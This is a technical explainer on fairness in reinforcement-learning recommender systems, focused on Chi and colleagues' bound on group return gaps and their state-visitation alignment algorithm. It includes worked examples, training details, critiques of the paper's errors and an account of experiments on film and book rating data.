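In the engaged/bored example, the engaged state is 1 and the bored state is 0. A function with a slope of at most 1 can differ by at most 1 between the two states, so the Wasserstein-1 distance is the difference between the groups' engaged shares, 0.859 − 0.753 = 0.106. A function with values between −1 and 1 can differ by up to 2, so the total variation distance is 0.212.

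### The three sources of a gap

Chi and three co-authors had already studied the one-step case in *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression* (2021). They showed that the difference in a model's error between two groups is at most the sum of two distances. The first is the distance between the two groups' distributions of true values. The second is the distance between the distributions of the model's predictions for people in each group who have the same true value.

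The theorem for returns follows a similar plan. Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the groups' state visitation distributions under their own policies. Then

Δ ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) × [ max |r₀ − r₁| + R × D + d_F(μ₀, μ₁) ].

D measures the difference between the policies. In each state s, add up the differences between the probabilities that the two policies give to each action:

d(s) = Σₐ |π₀(a | s) − π₁(a | s)|.

D is the smaller of two averages of d(s), one over the states that group 0 visits and the other over the states that group 1 visits.

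**The proof.** The return is the average reward under the occupancy measure, divided by 1 − γ. Writing ρ₀ and ρ₁ for the groups' occupancy measures gives

(1 − γ)(η₀ − η₁) = Σ r₀ρ₀ − Σ r₁ρ₁,

where the sums run over all pairs of state and action. Now subtract and add Σ r₁ρ₀. This is the average reward that group 0 would have if it kept its own states and recommendations but had group 1's reward function:

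(1 − γ)(η₀ − η₁) = Σ (r₀ − r₁)ρ₀ + Σ r₁(ρ₀ − ρ₁).

The sum containing r₀ − r₁ is an average of reward differences, so its size is at most the largest difference, which gives the reward term.

Next, split the sum containing ρ₀ − ρ₁. An occupancy measure is a visitation distribution times a policy, so ρ₀ = μ₀π₀ and ρ₁ = μ₁π₁. Subtracting and adding Σ r₁μ₀π₁ gives

Σ r₁(ρ₀ − ρ₁) = Σ r₁μ₀(π₀ − π₁) + Σ r₁π₁(μ₀ − μ₁).

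The part containing π₀ − π₁ compares the two policies in the states that group 0 visits. Since no reward exceeds R, its size is at most R times the average of d(s) over those states, which gives the policy term.

The part containing μ₀ − μ₁ compares the states the groups visit. Let r̄₁(s) be group 1's average reward in state s under its own policy. This part equals the average of r̄₁ over group 0's states minus its average over group 1's states. If r̄₁ belongs to F, the difference is at most the visitation term, d_F(μ₀, μ₁), because the IPM is the largest such difference over all functions in F.

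Repeating the argument with the groups swapped gives the same bound, but with d(s) averaged over group 1's states, so the bound holds with the smaller of the two averages. Dividing by 1 − γ completes the proof.

The **reward term** is the largest difference in reward between the groups for any combination of state and recommendation, even one that users almost never encounter. A single film that men and women rate very differently can therefore make the bound large. The policy does not affect this term, because the reward functions are part of the MDPs.

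The **policy term** is zero if both groups face the same policy. A group-aware policy counts as two policies. Suppose it offers men a comedy with probability 0.7 and a drama with probability 0.3, and offers women each with probability 0.5. Then d(s) is 0.4. If d(s) is 0.4 in every state, with R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the policy term adds 4 to the bound.

That figure can be far too pessimistic because R depends on where the reward scale has its zero, while the gap does not. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward on a scale from 0 to 1 halves R, and with it the policy term, but leaves the gap unchanged.

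Starting states and transitions affect the bound only through its visitation term, which depends on the states that users end up visiting. The policy also influences those states. Chi and colleagues try to reduce this term by training.

The bound can fail if the average rewards do not belong to F. Suppose the engaged and bored states are half a unit apart instead of one unit. The Wasserstein-1 distance halves to 0.053 and the bound falls to 0.53, but the gap is still 1.06. The reward now rises by 1 over half a unit, a slope of 2, so it no longer belongs to the class of functions with a slope of at most one. Multiplying the distance by the reward's actual slope restores the bound.

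MMD has the same problem. If the similarity between two states is exp(−(s − s′)²/2), with the states back at 0 and 1, the MMD between the groups is about 0.094. Multiplying by 10 gives 0.94, again less than the true gap. The reward function's norm in this kernel space is about 1.26, above the limit of one, and multiplying 0.94 by this norm gives a valid bound of 1.18. A small measured distance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how steeply rewards change on the same scale.

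### A second version with occupancy measures

Chi and colleagues also prove a shorter bound:

Δ ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) × [ max |r₀ − r₁| + d_F(ρ₀, ρ₁) ].

Here the functions in F assign a number to each state-action pair, and F must contain both reward functions. The proof subtracts and adds a term only once, then applies the definition of an IPM to Σ r₁(ρ₀ − ρ₁), so a single distance replaces the policy and visitation terms.

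The occupancy version can be much tighter when two policies recommend similar items. Suppose the groups visit the same states, but one always hears a song's studio recording and the other always hears a live recording. The two policies' recommendation probabilities do not overlap, so d(s) is 2. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the policy term is 20, twice the largest possible gap if rewards run from 0 to 1. If the two recordings are 0.05 apart and rewards have a slope of at most one, the occupancy version gives a bound of 0.5.

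Chi and colleagues nevertheless base their main algorithm on the visitation version. They found that training this way was more stable and took less computation, since it does not require a separate policy for each group.

### The bound in the worked example, and a missing factor

The engaged/bored example has three variants, each with a single difference between the groups. In all three, γ = 0.9 and recommendations have no effect, so the policy term is zero.

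| What differs in group B | Reward difference | Visitation distance | Bound | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged users stay engaged less often | 0 | 0.106 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Users start bored | 0 | 0.156 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Engaged users yield a reward of 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

When the groups differ in transitions or starting states, the bound equals the gap, because the reward (1 when engaged, 0 when bored) is the function that most separates the two distributions. When the rewards differ, the bound is slightly too high, because it applies the 0.1 difference at all times, although the difference arises only when users are engaged, which is about 86% of discounted time.

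In a remark after the theorem, Chi and colleagues simplify the bound for groups with the same rewards and the same policy:

Δ ≤ d_F(μ₀, μ₁).

This simplified bound leaves out the factor 1/(1 − γ). In the variant with different transitions, it would give the false inequality 1.06 ≤ 0.106. The remark after the occupancy version has the same error, although the proofs of both theorems keep the factor. The simplified bound would be correct for a gap on Wen and colleagues' scale, which already includes a factor of 1 − γ.

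The case for making visits alike holds despite the error. If the distance is zero, the gap is zero with or without the factor, and a constant factor does not change which policy has the smallest distance. The error matters when someone uses a measured distance to guarantee a limit on the gap. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, the visitation distance must be at most 0.01 when γ = 0.9, and at most 0.001 when γ = 0.99. Under the simplified formula, a distance of 0.1 would seem to be enough in both cases.

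### Why a large bound does not prove a gap

If the bound is below ε, return parity holds. Parity can also hold when the bound is above ε, because the groups can differ in ways that do not affect their returns.

Suppose one group watches only comedies and the other only dramas, and everyone is always engaged. If the two states are one unit apart, the visitation distance is 1 and the bound is 10. Both groups still have a return of 10, so there is no gap. A platform that aligned these visits would change what people watch without making the service fairer.

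Differences in state visits and rewards can also cancel each other out. In the engaged/bored example, suppose group B stays engaged less often but yields a reward of 1.14 when engaged. Both groups then have a return of about 8.59, while the bound is about 2.6. If the platform kept B's users engaged as often as A's, B's return would rise to about 9.80 and open a gap of 1.20. Aligning visits therefore reliably equalizes returns only when the groups' rewards are nearly the same, an assumption Chi and colleagues make before introducing their algorithm.

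Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues use a different bound that ignores differences with no effect on reward. Their bisimulation distance compares a user from one group in one state with a user from another group in the same or a different state. It equals the difference in their expected immediate rewards plus γ times the Wasserstein distance between their distributions over next states. The Wasserstein distance uses the bisimulation distance to measure how far apart those next states are, so the total also includes differences in later rewards.

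They prove that the difference between the two users' returns cannot exceed this distance. For the comedy and drama viewers, the distance is zero because both always receive the same reward. For engaged users in groups A and B of the original example, it is 1.06, exactly the gap between their returns. Computing the distance requires knowing how each group's states change. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues estimate the next-state distributions with a learned model, whereas a visitation distance needs only a sample of the states each group visited.

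### Which source is responsible?

A visitation distance also does not show why the groups' visits differ. A group may have started in worse states, it may respond differently to the same recommendation, or the policy may treat it differently. Deng and colleagues try to separate these explanations with a causal model, asking how the return would change if only a group's identity changed.

At each step, they split the difference in reward into two parts. The direct effect is the change in reward if group membership changed but the states and actions stayed as they were. The indirect effect comes from the different states and actions that group membership leads to. Under their assumptions, they estimate the direct effect of moving from group 0 to group 1 as

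Σ (E[R | group 1, s, a] − E[R | group 0, s, a]) × Pr(s, a | group 0).

Here R is the reward at that step, and the sum runs over states and actions. When discounted and added up over time, this sum matches the reward part of Chi and colleagues' proof before they replace that part with its largest possible size. The indirect effect matches the part containing ρ₀ − ρ₁, so the two analyses split the gap in the same way. Deng and colleagues keep the signs, so their parts add up exactly to the gap, and one part can cancel another. Chi and colleagues give up that exactness to get a distance that an algorithm can reduce.

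Deng and colleagues then apply the same test to the next state, and say that an environment has dynamics fairness if group membership directly influences neither the reward nor the next state. This definition distinguishes two of the variants above, both of which show a visitation distance. When group B stays engaged less often, group membership directly affects the next state, so the environment lacks dynamics fairness. When group B only starts bored, the environment has dynamics fairness and the whole gap comes from the starting states.

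One test of the method used a simulation in which an agent allocates resources to two communities with problems such as rat infestations. Across dozens of versions of the simulation, the estimated direct effects were close to zero when neither community had a built-in advantage, and they grew with the size of the advantage. This supports the formulas in settings where the causal model is correct. Logs from a real recommender are harder to interpret because men and women may differ in some way that the recorded state omits, such as how much free time they have. The method may then count the effect of that difference as a direct effect of gender.

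A zero estimate does not prove dynamics fairness, because the formula averages over states and an advantage in some states can cancel a disadvantage in others.

When dynamics fairness fails, equal long-term returns often require different treatment of the groups. Deng and colleagues state this as a general conclusion, but it has exceptions. If the engaged/bored service adds a second type of item that keeps engaged users in both groups engaged with probability 0.85, recommending only that type to everyone gives both groups a return of about 8.03. This identical treatment closes the gap by raising group B's return by about 0.5 and lowering group A's by about 0.56.

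Their experiments also include a method that pushes the two groups toward similar states, similar to state visitation alignment. It reduced the gap in returns but lowered overall performance by reducing the better-off group's return. The team's own method constrains the estimated return gap and allows different treatment when the dynamics are unfair. It also reduced the gap considerably, with only a small loss in performance.

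In *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, Lear and Zhang (2025) divide the gap among its causes differently, by comparing the policy with one that never offers treatment. They study how much people's qualifications, such as credit scores, improve over time. One part of the gap comes from the immediate effects of the policy's decisions, another from the later states those decisions lead to, and the rest would exist even if nobody received treatment. In the engaged/bored example, a comparable analysis would attribute the whole gap to the environment, because recommendations there change nothing.

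Lear and Zhang show that when a policy gives the same chance of treatment to any two people who would benefit equally, the immediate part of the gap disappears if both groups visit states with the same distribution of benefits, but can remain if the distributions differ. In their lending simulations, training changed the immediate part more than the delayed part, which builds up through later states. The delayed part may therefore be harder to remove.

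## How does the alignment method train a recommender?

Chi and colleagues add a second kind of training step to a standard reinforcement-learning recommender. The standard step improves the recommender's estimates of which items lead to high returns. The added step changes how the recommender represents users' states, so that the two groups' states look alike. Training alternates between the two steps, and the balance between them determines how much return the recommender gives up to make the groups more similar.

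### Learning the long-term value of an item

The method builds on standard Q-learning, which estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from recommending item a in state s and then making the best choice at every later step. The policy recommends the item with the highest value. With thousands of items and states made of dozens of numbers, a table of these values would be far too large, so a neural network called a deep Q-network (DQN) estimates them. It takes a state as input and outputs one value per item.

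The network learns from experiences of the form (s, a, r, s′): in state s the platform recommended item a, the user gave reward r, and the state became s′. The value of the recommendation should equal the reward plus the discounted value of the best next recommendation:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), taking the maximum over all items a′.

Training treats this target y as a fixed number and adjusts the network to reduce the average squared error,

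L_Q = E[(y − Q(s, a))²].

Each update therefore adjusts an estimate using the estimate one step later. Over many updates, late rewards come to affect the estimates for the early recommendations that led to them.

A recommender that always picked the item with the highest estimate would never discover that it had underrated another. Chi and colleagues therefore use ε-greedy exploration, in which the recommender picks an item at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimate. The value of ε starts at 1, so recommendations are random at first, and falls linearly to 0.1 over 160 steps. This ε is unrelated to the limit ε in return parity.

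The experiences go into a replay buffer, from which training draws random batches. Successive recommendations to one user resemble each other, but most optimisation methods assume independent samples, as *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) explains. Drawing at random from a large buffer makes the samples in each batch less alike. Training can also use each experience many times, an advantage that *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) points out.

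### The double-network target

The maximum in the target biases it upward. If every item is equally good but the estimates contain random errors, the highest estimate probably belongs to an item whose error is positive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) reports that if the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the maximum over m actions is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. That is 0.33 for two actions, 0.82 for ten and 0.998 for a thousand, so the bias is a particular concern for recommenders, which often choose among many items.

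Their remedy, which Chi and colleagues adopt, uses two networks. The online network Q chooses the next item, and a slowly changing copy, the target network Q′, supplies its value:

y = r + γ Q′(s′, a*), where a* is the item with the highest Q(s′, a).

Suppose the reward is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. In the next state, the online network estimates a value of 4.2 for a comedy and 4.0 for a drama, while the target network estimates 3.5 and 3.9. With the online network alone, the training target would be 0.5 + 0.9 × 4.2 = 4.28. When both networks are used, the comedy is still selected because it has the higher online estimate, but its value comes from the target network, so the training target is 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.65.

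The correction is partial because the target network is a delayed copy of the online one and shares many of its errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) instead trained two value functions, each using the other in its targets. This method outscored the older method on 47 of 57 Atari games. A new implementation of the recommender could use it, since the alignment step does not depend on how the values are learned.

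Two details need care in a rebuild. After each update, the target network's parameters θ′ move toward the online network's parameters θ:

θ′ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ′.

Chi and colleagues list τ as 0.99. Taken literally, that value would replace 99% of the target network at every update, so the target would barely lag behind the trained network. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* uses the same formula with τ far below 1. The 0.99 is therefore probably the weight on the old parameters, which would make τ 0.01.

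Chi and colleagues simulate sessions of 32 recommendations, but their formula for the target y doesn't treat the last one differently. The version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, multiplies the future value by 1 − d, where d is 1 at the final step and 0 before it. With this factor, the target at the final step in the example above would be 0.5. Without it, the target would include the value of a thirty-third recommendation that never happens.

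### One feature extractor per group

Chi and colleagues give each group its own feature extractor, a small network between the state and the Q-network. A state s from group 0 becomes the features h₀ = f₀(s), and a state s from group 1 becomes h₁ = f₁(s). Both sets of features go into the same Q-network.

The method needs the extractors because training cannot change a user's history, only how the recommender represents it. The shared Q-network takes the extracted features as input, so if they have the same distribution in both groups, its highest-valued items do too. The groups may still visit different states or enjoy those items unequally.

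Separate extractors also make the policy depend on the user's group. The platform has to know a user's group to choose the extractor, and two users with identical histories can get different recommendations because one is recorded as a man and the other as a woman. The groups share only the Q-network, although Chi and colleagues describe the policy as shared, so the policy term in their bound can be nonzero.

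### The training loop

The procedure, which Chi and colleagues call Algorithm 1, runs as follows:

1. **Set up.** Create the online and target Q-networks, the two feature extractors and an empty replay buffer for each group.
2. **Collect experience.** For each group, recommend items by the ε-greedy rule, observe the rewards, and store the experiences in that group's buffer.
3. **Update the model.** Draw a batch from both buffers and pass each state through its group's extractor. Adjust the Q-network and both extractors to reduce L_Q, then move the target network slightly toward the online one.
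4. **Align the groups.** Estimate the distance between the groups' features. Adjust the extractor of the group with the higher return to reduce it, leaving everything else unchanged.
5. **Repeat** from step 2.

Steps 2 to 4 can each run several times before the next begins. The main settings in the film and book experiments were:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Q-network | One hidden layer of 128 units |
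| Numbers in a state | 88 for films, 98 for books |
| Feature extractor | Hidden layer as wide as the state |
| Iterations | 400 |
| Updates per iteration | 10 |
| Batch size for updates | 10,000 |
| Buffer size | 200,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 |

The paper does not give γ, the design of the network that estimates the Wasserstein distance, or how many steps that network is trained for. Anyone reimplementing the method must take these from the code that Chi and colleagues released, which they tested with Python 3.6 and PyTorch 1.9, or choose their own.

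The stated goal weights each group's return by its share of the population, λ, but λ does not appear in Algorithm 1. As written, step 2 adds one experience per group at a time, so the groups' buffers grow at the same rate. If each batch then takes half its experiences from each buffer, both groups count equally in L_Q even when one has ten times as many users. Sampling from the buffers in proportion to λ would be closer to the stated goal.

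Algorithm 1 also does not specify which states to use for alignment. The replay buffers are the obvious source, but they only approximate the visitation distributions in the theory. They contain states from older versions of the policy, and uniform sampling gives late steps as much weight as early ones. Weighting each state by γᵗ would restore the discounting.

### Alignment with the Wasserstein-1 distance

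To estimate the Wasserstein-1 distance, Chi and colleagues train another network, the critic f_c, to approximate the function with a slope of at most one that best separates the groups. It assigns a number to each feature vector. The estimate is the difference between the critic's averages for the two groups:

L_Wass = (1/N₀) Σ f_c(h₀) − (1/N₁) Σ f_c(h₁),

where N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of sampled states. The critic's parameters change to make this difference as large as possible.

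Without a limit on its slope, the critic could make the difference arbitrarily large by multiplying all its outputs by a bigger number. The original remedy was to clip the network's weights to a fixed range. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that this produced overly simple critics and unstable training. They proposed a gradient penalty instead:

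L_GP = E[(‖∇f_c(ĥ)‖ − 1)²].

Here ‖∇f_c(ĥ)‖ is the critic's slope at ĥ = uh₀ + (1 − u)h₁, a random point on the line between a feature vector h₀ from one group and a feature vector h₁ from the other, with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The method samples points this way because checking the slope at every possible point would be impractical. The penalty pulls the slope toward one, rather than just keeping it below one, because the best critic has a slope of one almost everywhere along the relevant lines.

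The full objective is

min over the extractors, max over the critic: L_Wass − βL_GP.

Chi and colleagues set β to 10, which Gulrajani and colleagues found to work across many tasks. The penalty applies only to the critic, and the extractors are trained only to reduce L_Wass.

For example, suppose two sampled states from group 0 have the one-dimensional features 2 and 4, and two from group 1 have 0 and 1. In one dimension, the Wasserstein-1 distance is the average gap between the features when they are paired in order. Here 2 is paired with 0 and 4 with 1, so the distance is (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5.

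Take a critic of the form f_c(h) = kh. Its average is 3k for group 0 and 0.5k for group 1, so its objective is

2.5k − 10(k − 1)².

This is largest at k = 1.125, where L_Wass is 2.81. The estimate exceeds the true distance because the penalty discourages steep slopes but still allows them. For critics of this form, the excess slope is the difference between the group averages divided by 2β, so it shrinks as the averages get closer.

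Suppose group 0 has the higher return, so training adjusts its extractor. Lowering both its features by 2.5 gives −0.5 and 1.5. The groups' averages are now equal, so the old critic's average output is the same for both. But group 0's features are still more spread out, and the true distance between the groups is 0.5. A new critic, f_c(h) = |h − 0.5|, gives this distance because it averages 1 for group 0 and 0.5 for group 1. The critic therefore has to keep training as the features change.

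Gulrajani and colleagues train the critic for five steps before each step of the network it guides, and so does *Model-based Policy Optimization with Unsupervised Model Adaptation* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020). Five steps is a sensible starting value for a rebuild. The 2020 paper shares three authors with the recommender paper and uses a closely similar method. It works with simulated robots, using alignment to make features of real experience resemble features of experience generated by a learned model. Gulrajani and colleagues also advise against batch normalisation in the critic, because it makes the output for one input depend on the others in the batch, while the penalty treats each input separately.

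### Alignment with maximum mean discrepancy

The other version uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and needs no critic. If the kernel k(h, h′) gives the similarity of two feature vectors, the squared MMD is

MMD² = E[k(h₀, h₀′)] + E[k(h₁, h₁′)] − 2E[k(h₀, h₁)],

where h₀ and h₀′ are independent draws from group 0, and h₁ and h₁′ from group 1. Chi and colleagues estimate it from samples by

L_MMD = (1/(N₀(N₀ − 1))) Σ k(h₀ⁱ, h₀ʲ) + (1/(N₁(N₁ − 1))) Σ k(h₁ⁱ, h₁ʲ) − (2/(N₀N₁)) Σ k(h₀ⁱ, h₁ʲ).

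The first two sums each run over all ordered pairs of different samples within one group, and the last runs over all pairs with one sample from each group. Leaving out each sample's similarity to itself makes the estimate unbiased, or correct on average.

The similarity function is a combination of eight radial basis function kernels. A common form of this kernel is k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖²/(2σ²)), where the width σ sets how close two feature vectors must be to count as similar. The eight widths are 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10. Chi and colleagues use several widths because nobody knows how to choose the best one. Shen and colleagues used the same eight.

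For the features 2 and 4 in group 0 and 0 and 1 in group 1, the distance within group 0 is 2 and within group 1 is 1. The four distances across groups are 2, 1, 4 and 3. Writing k(2) for the similarity at distance 2, and so on, the estimate is

k(2) + k(1) − ½[k(2) + k(1) + k(4) + k(3)] = ½[k(1) + k(2) − k(3) − k(4)].

| Width σ | k(1) | k(2) | k(3) | k(4) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less (five kernels) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
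| 1 | 0.607 | 0.135 | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.365 |
| 5 | 0.980 | 0.923 | 0.835 | 0.726 | 0.171 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.980 | 0.956 | 0.923 | 0.048 |

If each of the eight kernels has a weight of one, the total is 0.584. The five narrow kernels contribute almost nothing because no two features are close enough together. They would matter if the extractors produced features on a much smaller scale.

Lowering group 0's features by 2.5, as before, changes the total to about −0.53. An unbiased estimate from four samples can be negative even though the true squared distance cannot. The error shrinks as the number of samples grows, and training needs only the direction in which the estimate decreases. Each MMD alignment step is one ordinary update of an extractor, with no inner loop of adversarial training against a critic.

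### Which group's features move

In each alignment step, Chi and colleagues identify the group with the higher return and update only its extractor, holding the other group's fixed. They say this makes training more stable and does less harm to the group with the lower return.

With the Wasserstein loss, each update moves the better-off group's features toward the worse-off group's. The update changes the better-off group's extractor to lower the critic's average output for that group's features if group 0 is better off, or to raise it if group 1 is.

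The protection for the worse-off group is limited. An alignment step cannot directly change how the recommender represents that group's states, so the group's recommendations stay the same until the next model update. That update changes the shared Q-network, partly in response to the better-off group's altered features. The rule also does not directly help the worse-off group. If the better-off group's new features are less informative, the gap can narrow through levelling down, in which the better-off group's recommendations get worse.

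Chi and colleagues do not compare their rule with updating both extractors, so neither reason has been tested directly. The closest evidence is from Shen and colleagues, who tried updating both extractors, holding one fixed, and using a single shared extractor. Updating both performed slightly better, but the differences were small. When they held one extractor fixed, it was always the same one, and they were not studying fairness, so their result is little evidence about harm to a disadvantaged group.

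The rule also requires an estimate of each group's return, but the paper does not specify how to calculate it. Adding up actual rewards from recent simulated sessions would be safer than using the Q-network's estimates, which tend to be too high. When the groups' returns are close, which extractor is updated may depend on chance.

### The update ratio controls the trade-off

Chi and colleagues trade return against parity by changing only how often alignment updates happen relative to model updates. They label each setting by the two update intervals, so at 1:5, alignment updates happen a fifth as often as model updates. In their tests, more frequent alignment reduced the gap between groups but lowered the overall return.

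The ratio acts much like the weight on a penalty. Let ψ be the parameters of the better-off group's extractor, α the learning rate and d the alignment loss. With plain gradient descent and small steps, one model update followed by n alignment updates changes ψ by about

−α∇L_Q − nα∇d = −α∇(L_Q + nd).

Making n alignment updates per model update has approximately the same effect as taking a single step on the combined loss L_Q + nd. The match is not exact because many optimisers rescale each gradient. One alignment update for every five model updates corresponds to n = 0.2, so the ratio of alignment updates to model updates controls the trade-off between L_Q and d. The coefficient β does not control this trade-off, because it affects only the slope of the critic.

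Too much weight on alignment can remove information that the recommender needs. The alignment loss does not depend on rewards, so it can reduce a difference between the groups' features even if that difference helps predict what people will enjoy. Shen and colleagues saw a similar effect with a simulated hopping robot, where more alignment steps improved performance up to a point and then made it worse.

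Chi and colleagues aim to keep the return gap within a limit, ε, but ε does not appear in Algorithm 1 or its losses. The method in effect penalizes differences in features without guaranteeing a maximum gap. The returns affect training only by determining which extractor the algorithm updates. Gaps of 5 and 0.01 lead to the same alignment update if the features are the same, and alignment continues even after the gap reaches zero. To meet a particular limit, a platform would have to train recommenders at several ratios, measure each one's gap, and pick one whose gap is small enough.

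A penalty can also directly target the gap in expected rewards between groups. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) adds such penalties to the training loss of a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The penalty disappears when the expected rewards are equal, even if the groups reach them through different states. It still does not guarantee that the gap stays below any particular limit.

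### Separate policies and more than two groups

In an appendix, Chi and colleagues describe a variant, Algorithm 2, that follows from the occupancy version of their bound. Each group has its own policy, value network and feature extractor. The alignment step works as before but compares occupancy measures instead of state visits.

The variant uses an actor-critic method. One network, the actor, proposes an action, and another, the critic, estimates the action's long-term value. This critic serves a different purpose from the one that estimates the Wasserstein distance.

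To handle thousands of items, each policy uses the Wolpertinger architecture from *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces* (2015). The actor outputs a point in the space of item descriptions, and this point may not match any real item. The system then finds the k real items nearest to it. *Breaking the Grid* (2026) describes a version that uses straight-line distance for this step. A value network scores those k items, and the system recommends the one with the highest estimated value. Suppose four films lie at 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 on a line and the actor outputs 0.42. With k = 2, the value network scores only the films at 0.4 and 0.5. If their values are 3.1 and 3.6, the system recommends the film at 0.5. With k = 50 and a catalogue of 4,000 films, the value network would score about 1% of the catalogue.

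For more than two groups, Chi and colleagues suggest using one extractor per group and leaving the model update unchanged. To limit the complexity, each alignment step could involve only the two groups with the highest and lowest returns. With seven age groups, this would mean aligning one pair per step instead of all 21, and the pair could change during training. Chi and colleagues leave this extension to future work. Dividing users into more groups would likely make the extractors harder to train, because each one learns only from its own group's users and would have less data.

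## What did the tests on film and book ratings find?

Chi and colleagues tested their method on simulated users built from film and book ratings. In all three comparisons, more frequent alignment narrowed the return gap between groups but also lowered the overall return. How well these results apply to real users depends on how realistic the simulation is, since a statistical model supplies most of its ratings.

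### How the simulation works

The film ratings come from MovieLens-1M, and the book ratings from Book-Crossing, an online community of readers.

| | MovieLens-1M | Book-Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | About 1 million | More than 1 million |
| Users | More than 6,000 | More than 278,000 |
| Items | More than 4,000 | About 271,000 |
| Rating scale | 1 to 5 | 0 to 10 |
| Groups compared | Men and women; under 45 and 45 or over | Under 35 and 35 or over |
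| Fewest ratings for an item to stay in | 64 | 32 |
| Fewest ratings for a user to stay in | 20 | 16 |

When the recommender picks an item, the simulated user rates it, and that rating is the reward. Chi and colleagues rescale ratings to run from −1 to 1. On a linear scale, one star for a film becomes −1, three stars become 0 and five stars become 1.

Most of the ratings the simulation needs do not exist. MovieLens-1M has about 24 million possible pairs of user and film, and about 96% of them have no rating. Before rarely rated books and less active readers are removed, Book-Crossing has about one rating for every 75,000 pairs.

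*Large-scale Interactive Recommendation with Tree-structured Policy Gradient* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2018) used an earlier simulator of this kind that gave every unrated item a reward of 0. Chi and colleagues instead predict the missing ratings, as *Interactive Recommender System via Knowledge Graph-enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2020) did. They use matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. It predicts a rating by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. Fitting the model means finding the numbers whose predictions best match the known ratings.

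To imitate a service with one small group, Chi and colleagues also cut one group's data to a tenth, but they do not say which group. If they reduced the number of women in the film data, about 171 of the 1,709 would remain and men would be 96% of users. The fifth of these women set aside for testing would be only about 34 people. If they reduced the number of men, about 433 of the 4,331 would remain and women would be 80% of users.

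The recommender trains on 80% of the users and then serves the other 20%, who start with no history. It first offers each of them a popular item, then chooses the rest based on the user's reactions, and it never repeats an item. Every session lasts 32 recommendations.

The state summarises the session so far. A recurrent neural network, which updates a running summary as a sequence unfolds, takes in three things after each recommendation:

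- 50 numbers that describe the film, or 60 that describe the book
- 20 numbers that encode the reward
- nine statistics about the session, such as how many rewards were positive and how many negative

The state combines the network's summary with the same nine statistics. A film state has 88 numbers and a book state has 98, so the summaries must have 79 and 89 numbers respectively. Chen and colleagues encode a reward as a row of zeros with a single 1, whose position shows the reward's range. With 20 positions between −1 and 1, each would cover a range of 0.1. The network's inputs do not include gender or age, so the recommender uses a person's group only when it chooses a feature extractor.

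### What happened to the gap and the return

Chi and colleagues compared an ordinary deep Q-network with two versions that add alignment, one using the Wasserstein-1 distance and the other MMD. They ran each aligned version at several update ratios and averaged the results over five runs with different random seeds.

In every setting, more frequent alignment reduced both the gap and the overall return. MMD made training more stable than the Wasserstein distance did. On average, it also gave slightly higher returns but slightly larger gaps.

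The size of these effects is hard to judge because Chi and colleagues present them as learning curves, which plot return and gap as training proceeds, and give no table of final values. They also don't report the discount factor, γ, which affects the scale of the returns. Over 32 recommendations, the highest possible return is about 9.7 at γ = 0.9 and 32 with no discounting.

Chi and colleagues write in their abstract that the algorithm closes the gap "while maintaining the performance of policies", but in their results they write that gaps fall "at the cost of performances of policies in all environments", and they list this trade-off as a limitation. The second description matches the experiments better. The abstract's wording could be fair for a mild setting that gives up little return, but without figures readers cannot tell how much return is lost.

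The curves show the overall return and the gap between groups, but not each group's return, so they don't directly show whether the worse-off group gained anything or the gap closed only because the better-off group's return fell.

Chi and colleagues ran two further checks on whether alignment worked as designed, using men and women in the film data. The estimated MMD between the groups fell as alignment became more frequent. They also plotted the groups' state representations using principal component analysis, which compresses many numbers into the few directions that vary most, and the groups overlapped more after alignment. Both results suggest that the code works, but the first was almost guaranteed because the alignment step works by reducing MMD.

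The variant that uses a separate policy for each group and aligns occupancy measures produced broadly similar results in the same three settings, but its training was less stable.

### The missing comparison

The results include no other fairness method for comparison. Chi and colleagues tried constrained policy optimisation, a 2017 method that improves a policy while trying to keep another quantity within a limit, but left it out because its training did not converge. They suspect that the method needs a constraint that is a fixed function of state and action, whereas the reward gap changes from step to step and is hard to estimate.

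That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The gap can be written as a fixed function if the state includes the user's group. Each reward counts as positive for one group and negative for the other, and is divided by that group's share of users, so the expected total is the difference between the two returns. Estimating it may still be difficult, especially if one group is very small, but a single failed attempt is weak evidence that constrained methods cannot work here.

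Without another method for comparison, it is also unclear how good the trade-off is. Suppose an ordinary recommender gives two groups returns of 10 and 8, and random recommendations give both groups 2. If a service switched a random half of its users to random recommendations, the groups' average returns would fall to 6 and 5. The gap would halve, but both groups would be worse off, so this would not be a useful fairness method. To show that alignment does better, an experiment would have to compare the gaps under different methods at the same overall return.

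The comparison across update ratios is still fairly good evidence that alignment reduces the measured gap in this simulator. It varies the amount of alignment within one method, and the gap moved in the same direction in all three settings.

### What the simulated users cannot do

A simulated user never gets bored, changes taste or leaves. Chi and colleagues describe the reward as the user's rating of the recommended item, and that rating does not depend on what came before. A recommendation can affect later rewards only by revealing something about the user's taste or by using up an item that the system cannot show again. The simulation therefore leaves out the kind of harm in the engaged/bored example, where one group drifts into a worse state.

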